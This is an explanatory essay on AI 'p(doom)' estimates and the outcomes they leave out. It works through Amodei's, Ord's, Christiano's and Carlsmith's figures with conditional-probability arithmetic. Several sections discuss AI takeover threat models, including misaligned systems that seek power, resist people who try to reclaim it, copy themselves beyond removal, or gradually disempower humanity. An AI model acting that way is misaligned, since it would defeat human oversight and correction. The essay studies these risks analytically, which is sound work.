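# AI doom probabilities and the outcomes they leave out

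## What a doom estimate says and what it leaves out

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) brings about human extinction or some comparably final disaster. The term began on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, and spread to newspapers and conferences in 2023. People nearly always give it as a single percentage, which covers only the doom outcome. The rest of the 100% covers everything else that could happen, and few people who publish such figures explain how they would divide it.

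Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a partial exception. At a summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, who runs the news outlet Axios, asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%. Neither Axios nor two other accounts, TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, quoted him on outcomes in between.

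A 25% chance that things go really badly implies a 75% chance that they don't, but not a 75% chance that they go really, really well. AI could bring better medicines along with decades of mass unemployment, or it could help a government watch every citizen and stay in power forever. Neither outcome is really bad in the sense of destroying humanity, which is how Axios explained the question, but hardly anyone would say that either had gone really, really well.

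Windows Central simply subtracted, presenting a 25% chance of doom as a 75% chance of no doom. TechRadar went further and described a future "75% brilliant and 25% broken". It also interpreted the bad 25% more broadly than Axios did, including badly misused AI and threats to the systems that societies run on. The more kinds of trouble "really badly" covers, the fewer grim outcomes remain in the other 75%.

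Amodei may have meant exactly what he said. Some people think advanced AI will lead to either near-utopia or catastrophe, with little probability of anything between, and his answer is the purest form of that view. He may also have been speaking loosely and counting every tolerable future as going "really well". Other things he has said give some reason to suspect this. In the same conversation, Windows Central reported, he warned that the loss of white-collar jobs could push unemployment into double digits, and he expected that government would have to step in and provide for people. A year later he published an essay on pacing AI development, in which the programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, found a scenario of persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and other nuisances. Humanity survives in that scenario, though the world is an unhappy one. Still, mass unemployment or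 persistent botnets could come before a very good future, so neither remark shows what Amodei expects in the long run.

### Three kinds of headline estimate

A headline estimate is any single published probability of AI catastrophe, and the remainder is one minus that estimate. How much a reader can learn about the remainder depends on how someone arrived at the estimate.

Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate. He gave no steps or inputs, so an outsider cannot tell which good or bad futures he had in mind. A careful author can at least define the event, as the mathematician Gowers (2026) does at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he says that "x-risk" means only extinction by AI. The remaining probability therefore includes any AI takeover that people survive, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world against human wishes.

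Other people multiply. They break the road to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and take the product, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did for AI systems that seek power. Take three invented steps at 80%, 50% and 25%. Their product is 10%, which somebody else might have offered from the gut, but now the other 90% has some visible structure:

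- 20% of all the probability drops out because the first step never happens.
- 40% gets past the first step and stops at the second.
- 30% gets past both and stops at the third.

Even so, the model shows only the step at which a world avoids catastrophe. A world that avoids it at the last step, after dangerous systems already exist, may still be in poor shape.

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, from *The Precipice* (2020), is a total for all existential risks over a century, including AI. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. The difference between a total and an AI-only figure is easy to overlook, because the probability remaining after an AI-only figure includes disasters with other causes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites forecasts that give an idea of the size of this difference,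 from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Those systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%, and the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. If both figures refer to disasters of about the same scale, the probability remaining after the AI figure includes more than 3.5 percentage points of catastrophe from other causes.

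### How people quoted the numbers in 2026

Bare personal estimates get most of the attention, and in September 2026 they reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which listed Hubinger's figure alongside older ones from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei. The article repeated Amodei's 25% but left out his 75%.

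Other articles also left out details. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, but still listed the figures side by side.

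Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, gives a probability of AI doom but doubts that anyone can estimate it well. Scribner reports that in August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in October he told the Guardian that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. He said that he was not predicting anything, and that he wanted people to grasp that something extremely serious could happen. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the figure was based on neither science nor research.

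| Person | Figure | Event | Remark on the rest, in the same article | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction within a decade | none | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction in the coming decades | none | 凤凰网 |
| Elon Musk | as high as 20% | unspecified | "Most likely it'll be good" | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | 75% "really, really well" | Axios |
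| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | unspecified | none | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | unspecified | none | Scribner |

Hinton explains his number by saying that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Both comparisons convey why 10% is a lot, but they also tend to make readers assume that the other 90% is a good outcome, which nobody has argued for. A car or plane that avoids an accident gets its passengers where they were going, but AI development has no agreed destination.

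Some critics reject p(doom) estimates altogether. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because AI has never caused an extinction and forecasters have no record to measure against. If they are right, the criticism applies at least as strongly to probabilities for the other outcomes, which people have studied less. But even a very low doom estimate leaves those outcomes to be described. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 0.1% still has to describe the other 99.9%. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects instead to the binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption, which she thinks draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

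### The arithmetic of the remainder

The outcomes that a doom estimate does not count as catastrophe fall into at least three categories. A flourishing outcome is a lasting future that achieves most of the value that was possible. A mediocre outcome may be tolerable, or even good by today's standards, but falls far short of what was possible. A troubled outcome involves serious continuing harm, such as repression, war or repeated disasters.

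Troubled outcomes are plausible. Scribner charts expert estimates for 2025 to 2030, collected by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. On the current path, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, and from false information at 12.8%. "Catastrophic" can hardly mean human extinction here, so an estimate of extinction risk would not count most of these events. Whether they would cause lasting harm is a separate question.

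Putting numbers on the categories requires conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave a verbal example. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens most people could die. Both statements are conditional. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as also seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is an unconditional statement. To get from the conditional statement about losing control to an overall probability, a reader would need to know how likely Christiano thinks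 it is that somebody builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and then add any risk that arises in other ways.

For the remainder, the useful condition is that no catastrophe happens. Suppose somebody puts catastrophe at 10% and flourishing at 20%. Together they make 30%, so 70% is unaccounted for. To find the make-up of the remainder, set the catastrophic 10% aside and rescale the other 90% so that it counts as the whole, which means dividing by 0.9:

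P(flourishing | no catastrophe) = P(flourishing) / (1 − P(catastrophe)) = 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22

The vertical bar means "given". Flourishing makes up 22% of the remaining 90%, and the unaccounted-for 70% makes up the other 78%. Multiplying these shares by 0.9 converts them back to the original scale.

When the estimated chance of catastrophe is low, a 20% overall chance of a flourishing future is close to a 20% chance of one if we avoid catastrophe, so confusing the two does little harm. The gap grows as the estimate rises. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the same 20% overall chance of flourishing means a 50% chance if we avoid catastrophe (0.20 divided by 0.40). A pessimist about catastrophe can therefore be an optimist about what happens without one, and the reverse is also possible. Taken literally, Amodei's figures imply a 100% chance that things go really well if they do not go really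 badly (0.75 divided by 0.75).

Rescaling also helps when the headline estimate changes. If a new safety method cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 5% and leaves the make-up of the remainder unchanged, the probability of flourishing rises from 20% to about 21% (22% of 95%). Of the five percentage points saved, about one goes to flourishing and about four go to the unaccounted-for outcomes. On the all-or-nothing view, nearly all five would go to flourishing. The assumption of a fixed make-up could be wrong in either direction. The method might also improve worlds that would have survived anyway, or the worlds it rescues might only narrowly escape catastrophe and remain fragile.

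For some decisions, an estimate of the probability of doom is enough. Gowers estimates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He can conclude that the work is worth doing without a theory of what the survivors' world would be like. Other decisions also depend on what form the outcome takes. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios* (1996) about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but did not think seriously about what form it would take. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles.

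Similarly, a doom estimate for AI leaves open how the remaining probability splits between flourishing, mediocre and troubled outcomes. The evidence on this includes surveys of AI researchers that cover the whole range from extremely good to extremely bad. The other open question is what goes wrong in research priorities and policy if nobody studies that split.

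## Finding out which event the number counts, and by when

People who publish a probability of AI catastrophe may mean any of four events, and each one leaves out a different set of outcomes. Readers can't divide the remaining probability among those outcomes without knowing which event the author meant.

Gowers chose human extinction, the narrowest of these events. The remaining probability covers every future with survivors, including one where AI systems keep a few thousand people in a reserve.

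AI takeover is a different event from human extinction. People could survive a takeover, and they could also die out in a war without one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal human extinction within the following three centuries. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction by takeover. Shlegeris's estimates therefore leave about a 65% chance of no takeover, but a 91% chance of no extinction by takeover. The 26-point difference is the chance of a takeover that leaves some people alive, though perhaps not many. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of everyone now living, on average.

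Toby Ord estimates the probability that humanity's long-term potential will be destroyed, whether by extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. His "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we create, so a future full of artificial minds would not count as a catastrophe just because its inhabitants were not biological.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom casts the net wider. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he counts four kinds of catastrophe:

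- Extinction, if it comes before humanity reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the most productivity and control over nature that anyone could attain.
- Permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches that level.
- Flawed realisation, where humanity reaches it but the result is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination, where humanity reaches it with good prospects and then wrecks them.

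Bostrom's one-sentence definition also refers to destroyed potential, but he and Ord differ more than that shared wording suggests. Suppose a civilisation stays at roughly today's level of technology for a million years out of habit, though it could do better. Bostrom would call this permanent stagnation and count it as a catastrophe. On the most natural reading of Ord, it isn't one, because nobody has destroyed the civilisation's potential. One minus Ord's number therefore includes this future, since it is the chance that humanity keeps its potential, whether or not humanity ever uses it.

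### What it takes to keep potential

Ord can also be read in less natural ways, because he deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. He suggested that potential could be either the value of the best future still open to us or the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy. In a long footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) works through the trouble caused by leaving the question open.

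Carlsmith has trouble with the word "open". Wonderful futures stay open to a totalitarian regime, or to a ruling AI system, in the sense that it could choose them if it wanted to, though it may be exceedingly unlikely to want to. He compares this with his own freedom to jump out of a window.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the best future is worth 100 points, a drab one is worth 5, and humanity has an even chance of each, so the expected value is 52.5. A regime then takes power that could steer towards the best future but has only a 1% chance of doing so. Measured by the best future still open, humanity has lost nothing, but the expected value has dropped to about 6. Ord's best-policy approach doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on who "we" are. If "we" includes the regime, the best policy is to choose the best future and the potential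 is intact, but if "we" means only the regime's subjects, most of it may be gone.

Defining catastrophe as a large drop in expected value brings other problems. Learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought would lower the expected value of the future, so bad news alone could count as an existential catastrophe. The definition would also have to specify whose probabilities to use and how carefully that person must have thought about them. Carlsmith leaves these problems unresolved and loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Because of the word "realistically", the regime that could reform but won't probably counts as a catastrophe instead of falling in the remainder. Two people who both cite Ord could agree on every fact about such a regime and still disagree about whether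 it is a catastrophe.

### Ord's one in six

*The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reproduces the separate estimates behind Ord's total. The article describes Ord as one of the organisation's trustees.

| Danger, largest first | Ord's odds for the century | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
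| Human-caused risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Pandemics that arise "naturally" | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million | 0.0001% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% |
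| Total | 1 in 6 | about 17% |

The separate entries add up to about 19%, but that sum double-counts cases where two of these dangers would both have struck. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is just under 18%, or about one in 5.6, which is close to Ord's one in six.

Quoting only Ord's AI entry leaves a remainder of 90%, but by his total, nearly seven percentage points of that are existential catastrophes with other causes. It's also hard to tell which AI scenarios the entry covers. Ord wrote mostly about a system that seizes control of the future, because he found that the most plausible route. He also mentioned a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, without saying whether the one in ten includes them. The slow slide might instead fall under "Other human-caused risks", which includes dystopian scenarios, or under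 neither entry.

Ord wrote that each of these figures could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%, which leaves a remainder of about 70% to 97%.

The five sixths left over from the total includes every good future, among them the very long and very good ones that Ord thinks humanity could have. It also includes all of these:

- A collapse of civilisation from which later generations recover.
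- A nuclear war or a pandemic that kills billions of people and leaves enough survivors to rebuild.
- A dictatorship, however cruel, that eventually ends.
- A world that reaches about 2120, when Ord's hundred years run out, with all the same dangers still hanging over it.

Disasters that don't destroy humanity's potential may make up a fair share of the five sixths that Ord's estimate leaves over. His one in 1,000 for nuclear war is the chance that such a war destroys that potential, which is much smaller than the chance of a nuclear war. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) pointed out that disasters that kill billions are probably far likelier than the ones Ord's book is about. 80,000 Hours cites a survey that suggested a more than 10% chance of a catastrophe killing over a billion people within a century. Some of those catastrophes would also be existential,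 so only part of that 10% would belong in the five sixths.

The same article mentions that the philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1%. This is much lower than Ord's figure, and some of the gap is surely real disagreement. But MacAskill's figure is for extinction alone, while Ord's also covers survivors who can never recover, so we can't tell from the two numbers alone how much of the gap comes from the different definitions.

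In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new figures. He had rounded his earlier estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. On AI, he thought the shift to language models had both good and bad effects, racing between companies was bad, and governments' growing interest was good.

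Ord hadn't rated the risk from nuclear war higher in the book partly because scientists knew of no way for an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to cause extinction, and he had no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. He was therefore counting most all-out nuclear wars in the remaining five sixths. If war has become more likely, as he then says, his estimate of existential risk from nuclear war may barely change, while the outcomes in the remainder get considerably worse. Covid is a smaller example, since it killed millions of people but was not, Ord says, an existential risk. He sets aside harms short of existential catastrophe at the start of the talk, which is reasonable given its subject.

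In the same talk he describes "existential security", a hypothetical state, not yet reached, in which existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity could survive the century without reaching it, so one minus Ord's total is only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe for a hundred years.

### Three answers from one person

Paul Christiano's estimates show how much one person's remainder can vary depending on the question. People kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, so in 2023 he answered several versions of the question. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

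| Event | Probability | How it breaks down | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds | 78% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 80% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other ways | 54% |

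The "other ways" include driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

Subtracting Christiano's 22% chance of AI takeover from 100% overstates the chance that things turn out fine. The remaining 78% includes 24 points for futures he considers irreversibly messed up: 9 in which most people die for other reasons and 15 in which humanity ruins the future in some other way. Subtracting his 20% chance that most people die has the same problem. The remaining 80% includes 26 points for messed-up futures: the same 15, plus 11 in which AI takes over but most people survive, at least for the first ten years.

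Christiano said to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build was closely related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. So the difference between 78% and 80% isn't meaningful. The drop to 54% is more reliable, because the 46% covers every takeover plus other outcomes, and a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes, however much his estimates vary.

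Christiano's 46% for "irreversibly messed up" may include some outcomes that humanity could recover from. It includes all of the 9% he gave to mass death without takeover. By "most humans die" he meant more than half, and a war that killed 60% of humanity could leave billions of people, who might rebuild. He later acknowledged that he had implicitly treated these deaths as nearly the same as extinction, and that this was imprecise. Any recoverable part of that 9% should be counted in the remainder, among the troubled outcomes.

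Other people turned his answers into charts, and one reader objected to treating "good future" and "irreversibly messed up future" as the only two possibilities. The reader's example was a dictatorship that AI keeps stable, with one immortal human holding all political power. Things are clearly going badly in that world, but whether they go badly forever depends on the dictator's psychology. The dictatorship might end after a thousand years, giving humanity another chance, and the long-run future could still be excellent.

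The objection seems right. A thousand years of tyranny is not irreversible, so it can't be part of the 46%, but hardly anyone would call it a good future. The reader also explained that it would make sense to rush ahead if a good future were certain, but to slow down and try to improve the odds if the most likely path led through a thousand years of tyranny first, even though the very long run would look good in both cases.

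### Cases that move in and out

A dispute on LessWrong began with the claim that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The person who made the claim was thinking of futures in which AI systems leave humanity the solar system and keep nearly all of the other four billion or so galaxies within reach. Many people wouldn't call that doom, since everyone might live on in comfort, but humanity would have permanently lost almost everything it could have had. If the claim is right, 70 to 78 of the 80 percentage points outside "doom" are futures in which humanity's potential is drastically curtailed.

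The same person suspected that people often give a low p(doom) in place of a claim of low existential risk, which is much harder to defend. Ben Mann of Anthropic, for instance, had put existential risk at 0–10% in an interview. That was an unusually optimistic claim if he meant Bostrom's event, but a fairly ordinary one if he meant extinction.

The replies went in several directions:

- People judge the future from where they stand now. Missing out on galaxies that nobody owns is not in the same class as everyone's death, and in ordinary English an "existential" threat is a threat to something's existence.
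- The middle case may be rare. An AI system that takes the universe and still respects human boundaries would be threading a needle. Others answered that sparing humanity would cost a superintelligence very little, and that training on human writing might leave it with enough concern to bother.
- The outcome may not be a catastrophe at all. Bostrom's definition protects the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes AI, and systems that chose to spare us might do worthwhile things with the rest of the universe.
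- "Drastic" needs a threshold. A future that realised 1% of humanity's potential could be astonishingly good, and one participant counted only losses of more than about 99.999%.

If value grows in proportion to resources, a future confined to the solar system would fall below even that last threshold, because one star is a far smaller share of four billion galaxies than a thousandth of a percent. If value doesn't grow that way, humanity might keep most of what matters with one star. The disagreement about words therefore depends partly on a disagreement about what makes a future good, which no definition will settle. The argument still produced sound practical advice, which is to give separate numbers for extinction and existential catastrophe, and to say how much of the gap is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but have lost most of their say over the future.

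Disempowerment could also happen without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the systems that societies depend on, until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. This would require only that current trends and incentives continue, not a sudden technological leap or openly hostile AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes a drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests and nobody can effectively reverse the change. It also points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the drift might stop partway, leaving people weakened but still able to recover.

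This drift is hard to classify. It is plainly not extinction, at least for a long time. Whether it is a takeover depends on whether AI systems can be said to govern "against human wishes" when people agreed to each handover. If the drift is irreversible and destroys most of humanity's potential, Ord and Bostrom would both count it. Under Christiano's three questions, it might be a late takeover or one of the other ways of messing up the future, and if it took longer than ten years, the 46% might not include it.

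Survival under lasting AI rule is also hard to classify. Carlsmith treats permanent, unintended human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, but he accepts that someone optimistic about what AI systems would do with the future could disagree. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to stay in charge, and sharing power with AI systems might be the right path if people choose it knowingly. On this view, two worlds could have the same rulers and living conditions, but only the one where humans lost power unintentionally would be the catastrophe he worries about.

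Specialists answering the same question differ on which outcomes it covers and whether those outcomes would be bad. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not make the future bad. Because respondents can differ in these ways, subtracting the median from 100% doesn't give the probability of any one set of outcomes.

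| Future | Extinction? | AI takeover? | Ord's catastrophe? | Bostrom's catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People live on under lasting AI rule that they never chose | no | yes | yes, if good futures are closed off | yes, if the loss is drastic |
| Institutions drift out of human control and nobody can reverse it | no | unclear | yes, if most potential is lost | yes, if the loss is drastic |
| A human dictator rules for a thousand years and then falls | no | no | no, if humanity recovers | no, if humanity recovers |
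| Good futures stay open and nobody ever takes them | no | no | no, if potential means the best open future | yes |

Every "no" in the table puts that future in the remainder. The dictator is there under all four definitions.

### By what date, and on what condition

If an estimate has a deadline, the remainder also includes catastrophes that happen after it. Carlsmith's deadline was 2070, so a catastrophe in 2071 would be in the remainder. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He first put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by then at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to over 10%.

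One participant in the discussion of Christiano's numbers gave a 10% chance of extinction by 2050 and a 60% chance of doom with no date attached. These estimates are consistent, because doom can come after 2050 and can leave people alive. But this person would look like a moderate in an article that quoted only the 10% and like a pessimist in one that quoted only the 60%. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, by contrast, has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction by 2050 makes up most of his probability of doom.

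Christiano's ten-year periods start whenever powerful AI arrives, and never start if nobody builds it. It also matters whether other probabilities assume that some technology exists. 80,000 Hours uses an older survey in which AI researchers gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). The researchers also gave a 75% chance that such machines would exist by the end of the century. Multiplying the two gives about a 4% chance overall. The other 96% includes 25 percentage points for cases in which the machines don't exist by then, and those cases don't show how well humanity would handle them. Answering that question requires keeping the 5% estimate and examining the outcomes in the other 95%.

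Assumptions about human effort can matter even more. Ord's one in six assumes that humanity recognizes these risks and takes serious steps against them. With business as usual, he thought the total would be about twice as high, which would leave two thirds rather than five sixths for all other outcomes. Christiano's 15% for takeover by systems that humans build also assumes realistic efforts to prevent it. With no effort, he put it nearer 50%, and perhaps 80–90% if the lack of effort went on indefinitely. He added that it wasn't clear what "no effort" would mean, since companies have their own reasons to want AI products that behave well.

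To interpret any headline estimate, a reader needs to know which event it covers, by what date, and on what condition. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% covers the death of all humans within a decade, but reports of it don't include his assumptions about regulation or safety work. Amodei's 25% is for a vaguely described event, with no date or stated condition. Carlsmith gives all three in unusual detail, naming the event, setting 2070 as the deadline, and stating the condition attached to each step of his argument.

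## Following the branches of a power-seeking risk model that end short of catastrophe

Carlsmith attached a probability to each step of his argument about power-seeking AI. He didn't calculate the probabilities of the outcomes that end short of catastrophe, but readers can do so from his numbers. By those numbers, misaligned AI systems are more likely to cause enormous damage but leave humanity with some of its power than to cause the catastrophe he was estimating.

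His argument concerns systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware:

- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.
- They plan with a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what power over people would gain them.

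Money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective. An APS system with flawed objectives may therefore seek power that nobody meant it to have, and resist people who try to take it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

All six of his premises have the deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

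1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and between them cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
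6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith had particular trouble with premise 3. He expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek unintended power in any situation. But a system only has to behave in the situations it encounters, and he thought that might not be so difficult if developers selected strongly against power-seeking during training and controlled what the system could do. On premise 5, he saw "a very big difference" between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human power, though he thought a world with that much damage would already look dire.

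### Where the other 95% goes

A future leaves the chain at the first premise that turns out false. The premise about incentives is second, so the share of futures that leave there is the 65% chance that the first premise holds times the 20% chance that the second then fails, or 13%. An appendix to Carlsmith's report lists the six chances of failure (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) but doesn't combine them in this way.

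| How the chain ends | Calculation | Share of all probability |
|---|---|---|
| No APS systems by 2070 | 0.35 | 35.0% |
| APS systems are possible, but there is no strong incentive to build them | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13.0% |
| The incentive is strong, but alignment isn't much harder than misalignment | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 | 31.2% |
| Alignment is much harder, but there are no trillion-dollar failures | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.35 | 7.3% |
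| Trillion-dollar failures, but humanity doesn't permanently lose power | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Humanity permanently loses power, but this isn't a catastrophe | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a 48% chance that no one will have both the means and a strong reason to build APS systems. His 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore depends about as much on his forecast of technology as on any confidence in how people would handle it.

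A future that leaves the chain has avoided only this one route to catastrophe by 2070, and life in it may still be bad. The 35% without APS systems includes futures where the research proved too difficult, but also ones where a nuclear war in 2045 destroyed the world's chip factories. In the 13% with no strong incentive to build APS systems, other kinds of AI still run much of the economy, and a government could use them to watch its citizens.

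The 31.2% in which alignment isn't much harder can still include terrible outcomes, because "aligned" here means only that the systems don't seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. A permanent dictatorship maintained by perfectly obedient AI systems would be in this group, though Ord would call it an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith deliberately left out cases where AI puts power in the wrong human hands, as well as catastrophes from misaligned systems that don't seek power.

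Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out some power-seeking catastrophes. Somebody might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might also seek power. For this reason, Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. That addition would lower the total probability of the branches that appear to end safely by the same amount.

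In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the premises are all framed around how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspected that this biased people's estimates of the risk downwards. Because of this framing, the table also makes no distinction between a world that leaves the chain in 2069 with the same dangerous systems still running and one that has made itself safe.

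### What trillion-dollar failures would leave behind

The 8.1% branch is the most clearly troubled of the six, and it is more than one and a half times the size of the headline estimate. The first four premises don't affect that ratio, because both endings require all four to hold. Once they hold, there is a 60% chance that premise 5 fails and a 38% chance that premises 5 and 6 both hold (0.40 × 0.95). Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 and gives premise 5 less than about 51% must think that trillion-dollar failures short of permanent disempowerment are more likely than the catastrophe.

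A trillion dollars is a low threshold for damage on this scale. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The outcomes on this branch range from a few very expensive accidents, after which the world fixes the cause and may go on to flourish, to AI systems permanently ruling half of humanity, or all of humanity losing power to them in 2071.

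In Carlsmith's milder scenarios, AI systems steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and each time humans contain the damage. Companies recall products, governments pass laws, and an especially frightening incident leads to international bans that nobody would have considered before. He cites nuclear power as a precedent. Countries such as the United States cut it back after accidents, which plausibly did more harm than good. A civilisation could respond to AI failures in the same way and end up safe but without many of AI's benefits.

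Humans might also be unable to undo the damage, or unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so. An AI system might have made so many copies of itself that removing them would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that make a fight too destructive. People might then compromise and share power with misaligned systems. Carlsmith calls these scenarios strange and doesn't analyse them in depth, but he thinks any world that reached this point would already be in a dire state. He also doubts the arrangement would last, since systems with long-term goals would still have reasons and plenty of opportunities to gain more power.

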